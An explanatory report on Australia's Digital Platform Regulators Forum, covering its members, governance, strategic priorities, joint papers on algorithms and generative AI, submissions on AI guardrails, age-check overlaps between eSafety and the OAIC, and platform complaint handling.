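# Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum: its priorities, work plans and reported results since 2022

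## What the forum is and how it sets its priorities

Four Australian regulators use the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) to share information and coordinate their work on digital platforms. Its members are the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG)* dates the forum's formation to 11 March 2022, though the four agencies had already cooperated less formally. No statute created the forum, and it has no powers of its own. In its documents, the forum uses "digital platform" to mean a service such as a search engine, social media, private messaging, a content aggregator or an electronic marketplace.

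The forum was set up to make its four member regulators more effective against large platforms and also easier for those platforms to deal with, two aims that are somewhat in tension. In the founding announcement, eSafety's *Digital regulators unite to help reign in market power of Big Tech*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant spoke of coordinating regulatory action to counter the power of the largest technology companies. The earliest version of the forum's charter, DP-REG's *Terms of Reference*, also tied it to the government's "Deregulation Agenda", which included streamlining overlapping regulation and reducing duplication. The terms no longer mention the agenda, but in its report for 2024–25, DP-REG's *Foreword from the Chair*, the forum still lists a lighter regulatory burden for industry among its purposes.

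### The members and their remits

Each of the four members has its own founding Act. DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) sets out their remits most recently. It is a non-binding agreement on cooperation, which the members signed between 28 May and 2 June 2026. An earlier DP-REG overview describes what each member does about platforms specifically.

- The ACCC enforces consumer protection and fair-trading law and promotes competition. It also ran two long inquiries into digital platforms, the first of which ended in 2019.
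- The ACMA regulates broadcasting, radiocommunications, telecommunications, spam, telemarketing and interactive gambling. Its platform work includes misinformation and the News Media Bargaining Code, which concerns payments from platforms to news publishers.
- eSafety promotes online safety under the Online Safety Act 2021. It handles complaints about online harms and works on industry codes and standards for harmful material.
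- The OAIC regulates privacy and freedom of information. On platforms it deals with the security of personal information, data breaches and technologies with a high impact on privacy.

These remits mostly divide the law by type of harm rather than by type of company or technology, so a single practice can concern all four regulators. One example is a service that uses an algorithm to decide what each user sees. This concerns the OAIC if the service profiles users, because profiling requires personal information. It concerns eSafety if the feed promotes harmful material, the ACMA if it spreads disinformation, and the ACCC if it ranks products in a way that misleads shoppers or disadvantages rival sellers. The agency heads listed much the same range of issues, from profiling and content moderation to product rankings on online marketplaces, when they chose algorithms as a shared subject in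 June 2022 (OAIC, *Digital Platform Regulators Forum names algorithms, digital transparency and increased collaboration*, 2022).

A regulator can have an interest in a practice without having power over it. In late 2023, platforms' obligations on disinformation were set out in a voluntary industry code, and the government was still working on a bill to give the ACMA new powers, as two government senators noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Government Senators' additional comments*.

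Other overlaps involve only two members. The ACCC expects to regulate digital platforms under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, and the ACMA expects to regulate telecommunications companies, so a scam that starts with a text message and continues on a social media service would concern both. Age checks concern eSafety and the OAIC because they exist to keep children safe but can require personal information from everyone who takes them. Digital Watch reported in *Online safety agreement signed by eSafety and OAIC in Australia* that the two regulators had signed a separate agreement covering age-assurance requirements.

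Dividing the law this way can also leave gaps. At a Senate inquiry in 2023, senators asked the forum's members which agency protected people who go on paying for subscriptions they do not use, and the members could not name one. On 22 August, Senator Shoebridge suggested to them that the field had "no lead agency". Elizabeth Hampton, a deputy commissioner at the OAIC, disagreed that this was why the four had come together, and said that each brought a "different lens" to the same issues. Creina Chapman, deputy chair of the ACMA, said that if there was a gap, it was "a legal gap", not a missing regulator.

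The exchange appears in the Parliament of Australia's *The way forward*, the chapter in which the committee's majority found the regulatory framework fragmented and recommended a new coordination body for digital platforms. The government senators replied that the forum already did this coordinating, and questioned how a new body would fit with the members' statutory independence. Chapman's answer does show that if no law covers unused subscriptions, the forum's four regulators cannot create one by sharing information. But the majority's proposed body would have had the same limit, because it would not have changed the members' day-to-day functions.

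### Structure and powers

Under DP-REG's current terms of reference, the heads of the four agencies make up the forum. They meet twice a year and set its broad direction, including its strategic priorities, a short published list of work the members agree to do together. A steering committee of senior officials meets every two months to exchange news, share information on issues that fall within more than one agency's remit, and discuss the forum's activities. A rotating chair sets the agenda, runs meetings and seeks the members' agreement on activities. A secretariat organises the meetings, circulates papers and takes minutes.

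The chair rotates among the members. Melanie Drayton, an acting deputy commissioner at the OAIC, signed the 2023–24 report as chair, and Nerida O'Loughlin, head of the ACMA, signed the next one. Under the earliest terms, both the chair and the secretariat rotated every six months. The current terms require only the chair to rotate and set no fixed interval, but the members review the chairing arrangements each year. The ACMA's page *Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG)* lists an ACMA contact address for the secretariat.

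The forum is not a decision-making body. It cannot alter its members' powers or functions, and its terms create no enforceable rights for platforms or the public. Members can still deal with one another, or with anyone else, outside the forum. Each member pays its own costs, so joint work depends on the resources the four agencies can spare. The earliest terms included a request that proposals for joint work be targeted and take account of each agency's resources.

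Cyber security and cybercrime are outside the forum's scope. Its terms of reference define neither, and its members count scams among their common problems, so the boundary is probably not sharp in practice.

BSA – The Software Alliance, an industry group, also criticised the forum's membership in its evidence to the Senate inquiry, objecting that it included only regulators and no policy makers or industry. The terms address this in a limited way by letting the chair, with the members' agreement, invite government departments, foreign regulators or platforms to observe or present. Other Australian regulators may join if all four existing members agree.

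These arrangements do not guarantee that the forum will continue. In June 2025 the ACCC ended a five-year inquiry into digital platform services and recommended, among other things, that the government endorse DP-REG as a permanent forum. In a joint statement, DP-REG's members supported this recommendation and cited the United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum as a comparable body.

### From a list of activities to three goals

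The terms of reference have gone through at least three versions. The earliest is undated but is evidently the one the forum released in March 2022. It provides for senior-level meetings every two months and gives the agency heads no role as a group. The second version, dated 16 September 2022, adds one. *Inquiry into the influence of international digital platforms*, the forum's letter to the Senate inquiry in early 2023, cites that version and describes a structure in which the heads agree on annual priorities and working groups carry them out. The third version followed the heads' meeting of July 2024.

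The description of what the members will do changed most between the earliest version and the current one. The earliest has a section on activities and outputs, in which the members agree to keep a contact list of staff who work on platforms, for use across government and by outside stakeholders. They also agree to share data and information where permissible, for instance on upcoming initiatives, submissions to consultations and market research. They agree to look for ways to build skills, such as shared training, conference places and secondments, and agree in principle to work together on common problems.

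The current terms have three goals in place of that section:

- To build capacity, by developing the skills and knowledge of staff and drawing on one another's expertise to avoid duplicated effort.
- To promote regulatory coherence, the forum's term for making rules that apply to the same platform fit together. Members share intelligence to find and address tensions between their regimes, and try to give industry and the public consistent expectations.
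- To respond to emerging risks and opportunities, by studying what new platform technology means for each remit and considering a strategic response where one is needed.

The goals explain the purpose of the cooperation better than the old list did, but they are harder to check. An outsider could in principle find out whether a contact list exists or how many staff went on secondment, whereas whether regulation has become more coherent is a matter of judgement. The 2026 memorandum keeps some of the old activities: it designates a liaison officer at each agency and provides that members may arrange joint training and secondments.

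### The cycle of priorities and reports

The forum's planning follows the Australian financial year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June. Its first full round shows how the steps fit together. The heads met on 28 June 2022, agreed on priorities for the coming year and published them the next day in a communique, a joint statement from the four agencies. Three working groups then took the priorities forward:

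- The Digital Technology Working Group explored platform technologies, including algorithms, and their regulatory implications.
- The Codes & Regulation Working Group promoted a coordinated approach to regulatory frameworks and worked to build the members' regulatory skills.
- The Data & Research Working Group tried to reduce barriers to collecting and sharing data and research among the members.

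The heads met again on 20 June 2023 to review the year and discuss the next priorities. The OAIC's communique of 4 July, *Digital Platform Regulators Forum puts generative AI on agenda* (2023), listed the new priorities and summarised the past year's activities, including a first working paper, a joint submission to the Senate inquiry and workshops on developing and enforcing industry codes.

For 2023–24, DP-REG made that summary a separate document, the "yearly wrap". It organised the wrap largely by that year's priorities, so readers can compare each priority with the work reported for it. The 2024–25 report has similar headings even though the priorities had changed, so it matches that year's priorities less closely.

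The forum moved to two-year priorities in 2024 but continued to report yearly. The heads met on 19 July that year, almost three weeks into the new financial year, and agreed on the three goals and the priorities under each. Their communique, DP-REG's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum publishes yearly wrap up and strategic priorities* (2024), refers to priorities for 2024–25 in a heading but to 2024–26 in the text below it. The current terms of reference still provide for annual priorities.

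The publication date of the fourth set is the least certain. DP-REG published it on an undated web page that does not mention a meeting of the heads, and no communique appears to accompany it. One of the page's measures of progress is to execute the memorandum of understanding by 30 June 2026. The last member signed the memorandum on 2 June, so the forum most likely wrote the page before then, in the first half of 2026.

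The table gives all four sets, close to the forum's wording.

| Period | Meeting and publication | Strategic priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Heads met 28 June 2022; communique 29 June 2022 | The impact of algorithms; increased transparency of platforms' activities and of how they protect users from potential harm; increased collaboration and capacity building between the four members |
| 2023–24 | Heads met 20 June 2023; communique 4 July 2023 | Assessing the impact of algorithms; improving digital transparency; increased collaboration and capacity building; understanding and assessing the benefits, risks and harms of generative AI, and how it intersects with each member's remit |
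| 2024–26 | Heads met 19 July 2024; communique July 2024 | To build capacity: increase members' regulatory capability on digital platforms; increase their capability to share information and intelligence. To promote regulatory coherence: collaborate on regulatory development. To respond to emerging risks and opportunities: proactive engagement with industry and government; understanding, assessing and responding to the benefits, risks and harms of technologies, AI models included |
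| 2026–28 | No meeting named; undated page, most likely from the first half of 2026 | To build capacity: continue both of the 2024–26 priorities under this goal. To promote regulatory coherence: collaborate on regulatory development, including to identify reform opportunities. To respond to emerging risks and opportunities: support "right-size regulation", meaning support for industry innovation that brings productivity and efficiency benefits while protecting Australians |

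In 2026 the forum also published its first document titled "work program", a list of activities for the following 12 months. It is also undated, but it describes events of 2025 as past and the memorandum as still to be done, so it dates from between the start of the year and the beginning of June. DP-REG based the program on the 2024–26 priorities, which were about to expire, so much of the 12 months falls in the period covered by the next set. Both sets have the same three goals, but some of the program's activities belong to priorities that no longer appear under the same name in the 2026–28 list.

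## Joint work on algorithms and generative AI

### How AI entered the priorities

The forum's first list of priorities, for 2022–23, mentioned algorithms, such as those that recommend posts or rank products, but not AI. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request, was added a year later. In the 2023 communique, OAIC cited "significant developments" in the technology over the previous 12 months. The same communique lists an examination of language models among the activities of the year just ending, so the forum's staff had begun studying the technology before it became a priority.

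In July 2024 the heads widened the wording, making AI models one example of the technologies they would study. The 2026–28 priorities do not mention AI. DP-REG reports that the members changed some priorities after a review but gives no reason for leaving AI out. Work on AI could continue under the priority of building members' capability, and the members also wrote of a growing need to explain how existing rules apply as platform technologies develop, which could easily include AI. But none of the four measures of progress for the new period concerns AI, and the only paper among them is about dispute resolution.

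### The paper on algorithms

Most of the forum's published work on AI consists of working papers, which examine a technology and its effects on each member's area of law. On 23 November 2023, OAIC (2023) announced the first two, on algorithms and on large language models.

DP-REG's *Literature summary* (2023) covers three uses of algorithms. Content moderation systems help decide which posts a platform removes or shows to fewer people. Recommender systems choose and order what each user sees, including search results and products. Targeted advertising systems match advertisements to people by inferring their interests and characteristics. The members did desktop research using existing resources. They sorted the harms of these algorithms by whether they affect individuals or society, and by whether they concern fairness, trust or safety.

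In all three uses, algorithms can reproduce existing bias, spread misinformation, and do particular harm to vulnerable users. The members found that the strongest evidence of harm from moderation concerned its effects on marginalised groups. They cited 2019 research in which systems trained to detect hate speech were more likely to flag African Americans' posts about their experiences of racism. In another example, a classifier rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and a phrase expressing love for the "fuhrer" 3% toxic.

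Many moderation systems estimate probabilities, so some error is unavoidable, and a platform has to balance the risk of wrongly removing posts against the risk of leaving harmful ones up. Matching files against a database of known illegal material is much more reliable. PhotoDNA, a widely used matching tool, has a reported error rate of one in 50 billion.

The evidence on other harms is weaker. Research on echo chambers and polarisation gave mixed results, and one study of a Russian influence campaign before the 2016 US election found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's attitudes or votes. But the paper's summary table lists echo chambers and polarisation under all three uses, next to better-supported harms, without indicating how strong the evidence is. To illustrate how recommender systems can promote misinformation, the members also cite a finding that false news stories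 were 70% more likely than true ones to be shared on Twitter. Users do the sharing, however, so the figure does not isolate the recommender's contribution.

Most of the studies came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. The members found little research on how these harms affect Australians, but they did have Australian court cases. In January 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers by presenting its hotel comparison site as a way to find the best or cheapest deals. Its algorithm favoured the booking sites that paid it the highest referral fees.

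The paper leaves out algorithmic collusion, in which firms' pricing software helps keep prices high, because the members limited themselves to the kinds of algorithm most relevant to all four. A drawback of choosing subjects jointly is that the group can leave out a serious problem for one regulator because it does not concern the others.

### The paper on language models

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot built on one turns the user's prompt into numbers and passes them through the layers of a network, which applies weights set during training. It then converts the result back into text. Some chatbots check the text for prohibited content before showing it. The model can produce a "hallucination", a false statement that sounds authoritative.

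For this paper, DP-REG drew on research, press reports and advice from seven experts at three universities and the Gradient Institute. The technical explanation is mostly clear but contains at least one mistake. The paper illustrates how much training data a model needs by citing a reported figure of one trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4, but parameters are the model's internal weights, not training data.

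On competition, the members expected the largest technology companies to have an advantage because they already had the data, computing power and money that large models require. They also thought that commentators might have overstated the threat to Google's dominance in search. They noted that Google Search already offered some similar features and that large platforms often copy or buy new technology. They cited Neeva, a subscription search engine that announced its closure in May 2023 despite having invested in language models.

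The paper then discusses the members' areas of law one by one. It treats the ability to write convincing false text as a different problem in each.

One of the ACCC's concerns about generative AI is scams. A scammer can feed a bank's genuine messages into a model to produce a better imitation, and can use the model to keep a conversation going until the victim gives something away. Models also make fake reviews easier to write, and chatbots can mislead shoppers by confidently giving wrong answers about purchases. The members noted that smaller firms may have less training data, so their models may make more of these mistakes and struggle to compete with those of the large platforms.

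The ACMA is interested in news and public information. Models can imitate news outlets and government bodies cheaply and in large volumes. In May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 49 websites in seven languages that used language models to write most or all of their articles. Some of the articles promoted conspiracy theories about vaccines.

When the false text is about a real person, it becomes a privacy problem and so concerns the OAIC. ChatGPT wrongly described a mayor in regional Victoria as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. He had been the whistleblower and had never faced criminal charges. The mayor was considering suing for defamation, but none of the four regulators enforces defamation law.

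eSafety deals with text that people use against someone. Offenders have used models to write convincing messages for grooming, sexual extortion and catfishing, which means deceiving a person with a false identity. The members also warned that models could automate abuse and flood a platform with it, with each message worded differently.

The paper does not apply Australian law to these problems or propose reforms. For those, the members attached a submission they had made to a government consultation on AI in July 2023. In the submission, DP-REG explained that the Australian Consumer Law already prohibits misleading conduct and applies to AI products as it does to others. Telecommunications companies had to trace and block scam calls and texts, but no specific law required anyone to identify and block scams on digital platforms. A voluntary code covered misinformation on platforms. The Privacy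 Act covers personal information that an algorithm creates as well as information that a company collects, but it exempts many private organisations with an annual turnover of $3 million or less. So in mid-2023 the same false message could fall under a binding rule, a voluntary code or no specific rule, depending largely on where it appeared and who was responsible for it.

### Multimodal models and immersive technologies

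In September 2024, DP-REG released a paper on multimodal foundation models, which can process and produce several types of data, such as text, images and audio. It examined these models because generative AI was rapidly expanding into images, audio and video. This time the members covered their regulatory frameworks in the paper itself rather than in an attachment.

The members' concerns were much the same as for language models: scams, misinformation, harmful content and people's loss of control over their personal information. In a summary the following month, DP-REG (2024) added that a lack of labelling requirements for AI-generated material, combined with highly personalised content produced at scale, makes harmful material more likely to spread. The members concluded that no regulator could deal with this alone.

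The fourth paper, DP-REG's *Examination of technology* (2025), covers immersive technologies, such as virtual reality headsets and glasses that add digital objects to the user's view. These devices can collect data on eye movements, facial expressions and heartbeat, which raises privacy risks and could help others manipulate the user. AI is a smaller topic here, discussed for instance as a way to create lifelike intimate content without the consent of the person shown.

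The members were cautious about the technology's prospects. They cited two forecasts of its market size in 2034, one of US$450 billion and the other more than seven times as large. They considered that current laws could address many of the harms where those laws apply. By then Parliament had also passed legislation to improve protection from scams, which addressed at least part of the gap the members had identified in 2023.

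The papers are useful introductions for staff who know one area of law and need to understand three others, but they are less useful to a company that wants to know what it must do. The papers on algorithms, language models and immersive technologies each carry a notice that they offer only general guidance and that nobody should rely on them as a statement of the law. The members did not test any platform or model themselves for the papers on algorithms and language models, so those two add no new evidence about how often the harms occur.

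Enforcement remains with each regulator, and the papers do not commit the members to a joint position on it. DP-REG gave some examples of members' enforcement in a 2024 letter to a Senate committee. eSafety had acted against an Australian adult who created deepfake intimate images. The OAIC had made determinations about the collection of facial images by Clearview AI and the retailer 7-Eleven, both in 2021, before the forum existed.

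### Submissions to government

The forum has made three submissions specifically about AI. The one with the most legal detail, from July 2023, responded to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' consultation on "safe and responsible AI". The members argued that the government should first look at what existing laws could do, then strengthen them where it found gaps, before considering a separate regime for AI.

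The members named several gaps. One was algorithmic collusion, which they had left out of the algorithms paper. If competing firms' pricing algorithms each learn that higher prices are more profitable, prices can rise without any agreement between the firms, and the members thought this was probably legal. They pointed to the ACCC's existing proposals for a general ban on unfair trading practices and a legal duty to supply safe consumer products. They also raised two problems for regulators. A company may keep its algorithms and code in another country, where an Australian regulator has trouble accessing them, and anyone could use generative AI to overwhelm a public consultation with submissions.

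The May 2024 letter to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence adds little to this argument. It restates the forum's support for using and strengthening existing frameworks, and otherwise describes the joint papers and each regulator's AI work at the time.

The October 2024 submission responded to a more definite plan, the department's proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The department published the paper on 5 September, according to DataGuidance's *Australia*. It proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten obligations for organisations that develop or deploy it, and three ways to put those obligations into law. One of these was a standalone AI Act, as the recruitment industry body APSCo explained in *AI Mandatory Guardrails in High-Risk Settings* (2024).

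The members did not comment on the ten guardrails, which they left to their individual submissions. They wrote about the choice of legal form, and DP-REG gave three reasons to expect serious practical difficulties with an AI Act:

- AI develops so quickly and unpredictably that a law about one technology may not keep up.
- A separate AI regulator could duplicate what existing regulators already require, such as transparency reports from platforms.
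- Consumers may not know that a company used AI to make a decision about them, and so may not know when or how to complain to an AI regulator.

They preferred the paper's second option, a framework that would set common definitions and leave enforcement to each field's regulators. They still opposed a separate regime, as they had in 2023, but now accepted that government needed a shared approach to defining and regulating AI.

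Some of these objections are stronger than others. The objection about pace also applies to a framework, which needs its own definitions, although the members asked for broad ones. The objection about duplication applies mainly to creating a new regulator, and existing regulators could in principle enforce an AI Act. A person with a complaint who does not know that AI was involved would still have to find the right body among several existing regulators. The members seem to have recognised this difficulty, because they asked for better coordination in directing complaints to the right place. They also mentioned that the British forum has a dedicated chief executive and staff, which their own forum does not have.

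All four members had an interest in the framework they supported, because it would have kept their roles intact, while a new regulator might have taken over some of their work. That interest does not make their reasons wrong. ACCAN, a consumer group with no such role to protect, supported a mandatory economy-wide approach in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024).

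### The guardrails proposal and the forum's influence

The government had not enacted the guardrails as of April 2026, according to bank-wiki's *Australian Mandatory AI Guardrails Framework (DISR, enactment pending)*. This is weak evidence because the entry is anonymous and misdates the proposals paper to 2023. If it is right, Australia got neither the AI Act that the forum had advised against nor guardrails through the framework it preferred, so it would be hard to count the submission as a success.

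In its 2023–24 yearly wrap, DP-REG wrote that its work on algorithms and AI had "helped to inform" the government's approach to safe and responsible AI. As support, it cited the July 2023 submission and said that members had continued to give advice. This shows that the government received the forum's views, but not that it changed anything because of them.

Agreement between the forum and the government is not good evidence that the forum influenced policy. The government's 2023 discussion paper had already suggested starting with existing laws, and the forum's submission endorsed this. In 2024 the forum chose from a list of options that the government had drawn up. Better evidence would be a government document that credits the forum for a decision, or a proposal that changed after the forum objected to it.

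In the following year's report, DP-REG made the narrower and better-supported claim that the multimodal paper had informed its own submission on guardrails. The submission summarises the paper and draws on it to argue that no regulator can handle these models alone.

The language-model paper also describes a clear case of a regulator changing a rule about AI, though eSafety did this with its own powers under the Online Safety Act. Industry associations had drafted a code for search engines, and the eSafety Commissioner objected that it did not deal adequately with generative AI. The associations revised the code, and eSafety registered the new version in September 2023. Since March 2024, it has required search engines to reduce the risk that their AI features will generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror content, and to tell users clearly when they are dealing with AI.

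## Transparency and overlapping rules

### The transparency priority

Regulators and users depend largely on platforms for information about what platforms do. The forum addressed this in its first list of priorities. In June 2022, the agency heads described transparency as essential to protecting Australians and pointed to the imbalance of power and information between platforms and users. They particularly wanted to know how platforms handle consumers' data and what effect their measures against misinformation have.

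The OAIC published a plan for the members to examine platforms' terms and conditions, analyse the reports that platforms publish, and possibly take further regulatory or enforcement action of their own where appropriate. A joint study of the terms or reports would have suited a forum without legal powers, since anyone can read those documents.

The forum does not seem to have published such a study. As of March 2026, none appeared on DP-REG's *Publications* page. The members may have compared terms or reports internally, but any results are not public.

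DP-REG's 2023–24 report described other work under the heading "Digital transparency". Members collaborated on consumer research, such as the ACMA's annual consumer survey and the OAIC's survey of attitudes to privacy. They discussed existing initiatives and reform proposals for making platforms more open. They also tried to reduce overlap between their own transparency arrangements with platforms, to limit the burden on industry.

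The surveys do not fit the 2022 plan well. DP-REG said that consumer research provides transparency about Australians' views, but the plan concerned platforms' conduct, which a survey of users can only partly reveal. Reducing overlap is more relevant, because a company wastes effort if several regulators ask it for similar information in different forms. But reducing overlap mostly benefits the companies, and DP-REG did not name any request that its members had combined or dropped.

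Transparency has not been a named priority since 2024. DP-REG's announcement of its 2024–26 priorities used the word only to describe its own yearly wrap, which "provides transparency into DP-REG activities". In the following year's report, DP-REG listed the work on consumer surveys under "Collaboration and capacity building" instead. The 2026–28 priorities do not mention transparency either. The forum has not explained the change. The members may have decided that each could get information from platforms more effectively on its own.

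At least one member still does the kind of analysis that the forum proposed in 2022. The ACMA reports to the government every year on the voluntary code about disinformation and misinformation. In its fifth report, it found that most of the code's seven signatories provided a substantial proportion of Australian data, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*. But the companies still lacked standard measures, and their Australian figures remained difficult to compare, a problem that the forum had identified in 2022.

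### Age checks and children's privacy

The communique that left out transparency also made regulatory coherence one of the forum's three goals. Age checks are a good test of that goal because they concern both eSafety and the OAIC.

Since December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. eSafety enforces the age limit. The OAIC's *Social Media Minimum Age* explains that the OAIC enforces the privacy provisions in the same part of the Online Safety Act, and that these provisions operate alongside the Privacy Act. Platforms therefore need effective checks that intrude as little as possible on privacy, as the law firm Allens also notes in *Key themes and actions for platform providers and their technology partners* (2025).

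The OAIC has also been writing a privacy code for services that children use, and must register it by 10 December 2026. eSafety's July 2026 submission on the draft, *Draft Children’s Online Privacy Code* (2026), describes in unusual detail how two members' rules can interfere with each other.

One difficulty is that a platform might have to apply three age limits: under 15 for consent under the draft privacy code, under 16 for social media accounts, and under 18 for pornography and other age-restricted material. eSafety suggested that the OAIC could let companies use a higher age for consent, such as 16, so they would have fewer limits to apply.

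The timing of age checks also differs. Under eSafety's guidance on the social media age limit, a platform can in some circumstances accept the age a user states at sign-up. It must then have other measures to find underage users later, such as software that infers age from behaviour. Under the draft privacy code, some services would probably need a stronger check at sign-up, because they might otherwise collect a child's information before they knew the user was a child. A platform could therefore follow eSafety's guidance and still not comply with the privacy code.

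The most difficult conflict is over how much information a platform may collect. Section 9 of the draft code would let companies collect personal information about a child by default only if "strictly necessary". eSafety worried that this might restrict tools that protect children. Software that detects grooming, for example, can combine the text of messages with users' ages, locations and habits. Platforms also look for suspicious patterns, such as an adult in another country quickly adding many Australian children as friends. eSafety asked the OAIC to make clear that "strictly necessary" includes the information such tools need.

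Both regulators' concerns are reasonable. A narrow reading of section 9 could make it harder to detect an adult who is grooming a child, while a broad one could let platforms collect a great deal of information about children by citing safety. Sharing information helps the regulators see this problem, but the OAIC still has to decide where to draw the line in the privacy code.

The rules are compatible in some respects. The draft code uses the Online Safety Act's definitions of the services it covers, so companies do not have to interpret two sets of definitions. eSafety also understood that the draft would allow platforms to check a user's age again when they had reason to doubt an earlier result. eSafety proposed that platforms reuse the result of one check for several legal purposes where appropriate, which could reduce how much information they collect.

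The forum's contribution to this is hard to judge. The OAIC has a legal duty to consult eSafety about the code, so the two would have had to discuss it anyway. eSafety's submission also refers to a separate agreement with the OAIC as a formal basis for their cooperation.

The OAIC and eSafety announced that agreement in April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner and Office of the Australian Information Commissioner signed a memorandum* (2026) gives the signing date as 23 April, but the agency heads signed it on 30 January and 4 February.

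Under the OAIC's *MOU between the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the eSafety Commissioner*, the agency heads meet at least once a year to review how the agreement is working. The regulators give priority to sharing information that points to serious or systemic breaches. Either regulator can transfer a complaint that belongs with the other, after considering whether to ask for the complainant's consent. They also agree to make reasonable efforts to consult each other before publishing guidance, where timing and resources allow.

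The agreement has no common standard for age checks or rule for deciding between safety and privacy. Its commitment to consult on guidance is probably the most useful part for platforms, which rely on guidance to work out what general terms such as "reasonable steps" require. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), a law firm, suggested that coordination among the forum's members should extend beyond general information sharing to guidance.

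Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill on 25 November 2026, requiring online services to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The members' rules must now also fit this law, which supersedes industry codes, according to *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026). eSafety and the OAIC may therefore have to work through some of the overlaps on age checks again.

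### The memorandum between the four members

The forum's own memorandum of understanding extends formal cooperation to all four members. Under its terms, which DP-REG has published in full, a member may choose to share information if it reasonably believes that:

- sharing may help another member regulate digital platforms, or otherwise serve the forum's objectives;
- no legal constraint prevents it; and
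- the recipient has agreed to receive the information, or information of that kind.

A member that wants information from another regulator can write to that regulator's liaison officer or steering committee representative. It should state why it wants the information, how it will use it, and who else, if anyone, it may share it with. The other regulator can refuse all or part of the request for any reason, unless the law requires it to share.

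A regulator that agrees to share information must first explain any conditions and check that the recipient can accept them. The recipient then agrees to take reasonable steps to protect the information and to follow those conditions, unless the law requires something else or the provider consents to it in writing. It also agrees to tell the provider about any leak of the information or legal demand for it, such as a subpoena or a freedom of information request.

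Suppose, for example, that a social media company promises to delete users' identity documents after checking their ages, but the ACCC suspects that it keeps them. If it does, the promise could mislead consumers. Suppose also that the OAIC has already investigated how the company handled personal information and holds the company's written answers.

The ACCC writes to the OAIC's liaison officer, explaining that it wants to compare the company's answers with the company's public promises and may show the answers to outside lawyers. The OAIC can see how this would help the ACCC enforce consumer law. It must then check whether the Privacy Act and any other relevant law allow it to hand over the answers. If it can legally share only some of the answers, it can send those. It might add a condition that the ACCC show the answers to nobody except those lawyers, which the ACCC would have to accept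 before receiving anything.

Some months later, a journalist asks the ACCC for the documents under freedom of information law. The ACCC tells the OAIC, which can explain why it thinks releasing them would cause harm. The ACCC must still decide the request according to law, because a condition in the memorandum cannot override a legal duty to disclose.

The OAIC could also have refused to share the answers at the start, for example to avoid disrupting its own investigation. The ACCC could then raise the disagreement with more senior staff, and eventually with the steering committee. But the memorandum gives the committee no power to make the OAIC share them. The ACCC would have to use its own powers to seek the answers from the company.

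In this example, existing legislation provides the power to share information. The agreement between eSafety and the OAIC identifies some of the relevant provisions, including Part 15 of the Online Safety Act for eSafety and Division 3 of Part 4 of the Privacy Act for the OAIC. The four-member memorandum adds a contact at each agency, a standard way to make requests and shared expectations about how recipients will handle information. These arrangements could save time, and staff may be more willing to share sensitive material if they know how the recipient will treat it. Publishing the memorandum also lets outsiders see what the members have agreed.

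The memorandum cannot lift a secrecy rule or give a regulator new powers to demand information from a company. It creates no binding obligations, so it cannot force one member to help another. Any member can leave with 14 days' notice, and the memorandum then continues among the others. Members could already coordinate and share information where the law permitted. The memorandum may make this easier, but DP-REG went further when it announced the agreement, writing that it "enables more coordinated regulatory responses".

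The agreement between eSafety and the OAIC is somewhat firmer than the four-member memorandum, although it is not binding either. It provides for yearly reviews and requires 30 days' notice to leave, while the four members "may" review their memorandum from time to time. A regulator that shares information under the eSafety-OAIC agreement must also name the legal provision that allows it, whereas under the memorandum the provider states the basis for sharing only "if relevant". Members that have both agreements can choose which one to use.

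### Complaints about platforms

Two regulators have rules about age checks, but people have no obvious place to take many ordinary complaints about platforms, such as losing access to an account or being unable to get a refund. The platform may handle these complaints through its own process, known as internal dispute resolution. If that fails, the person may need external dispute resolution, in which an independent body such as an ombudsman considers the complaint.

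The ACCC identified this problem before the forum existed. The 2019 final report of its first inquiry into digital platforms noted that consumers and small businesses lacked effective ways to resolve disputes, and recommended minimum standards for platforms' internal processes and an independent ombuds scheme. The ACCC repeated both recommendations in an interim report of its next inquiry, the *Digital platform services inquiry*. That inquiry's final report, in June 2025, again supported an external body (Gosby 2025, *ACCC recommends overhaul of digital platform laws*).

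The government initially chose a voluntary approach. In December 2023, Treasury (2023) published a request that platforms develop their own internal dispute resolution standards by July 2024, while two departments considered further options. DP-REG wrote in its 2026 work program that industry had "advanced a piece of work" on minimum standards, but did not state whether any platform had adopted them.

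Scams have received more attention. The Scams Prevention Framework requires regulated companies to give consumers an accessible way to report scams and to have an internal process for resolving scam complaints. They must also join an authorised external scheme if one exists, according to the explanatory material for the *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026). The government plans to authorise the Australian Financial Complaints Authority to handle external complaints about banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms.

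Having one body for all three industries makes sense because a single scam can involve all of them. Treasury's paper *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) explains that, under the government's proposals, companies that breached their obligations would share liability equally. The detailed codes and rules were still drafts when Treasury published the paper.

This would not help people whose complaints have nothing to do with scams. The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's *Digital platforms complaints insights* covers complaints from January 2023 to August 2025. More than 1,500 people had approached the ombudsman about social media and other digital platforms, although it had no power to help them. The most common subjects were access to accounts, fees and charges, and faulty products. Five companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Hubbl and Meta) accounted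 for 71% of the disputes. Complaints rose by nearly 30% in 2024.

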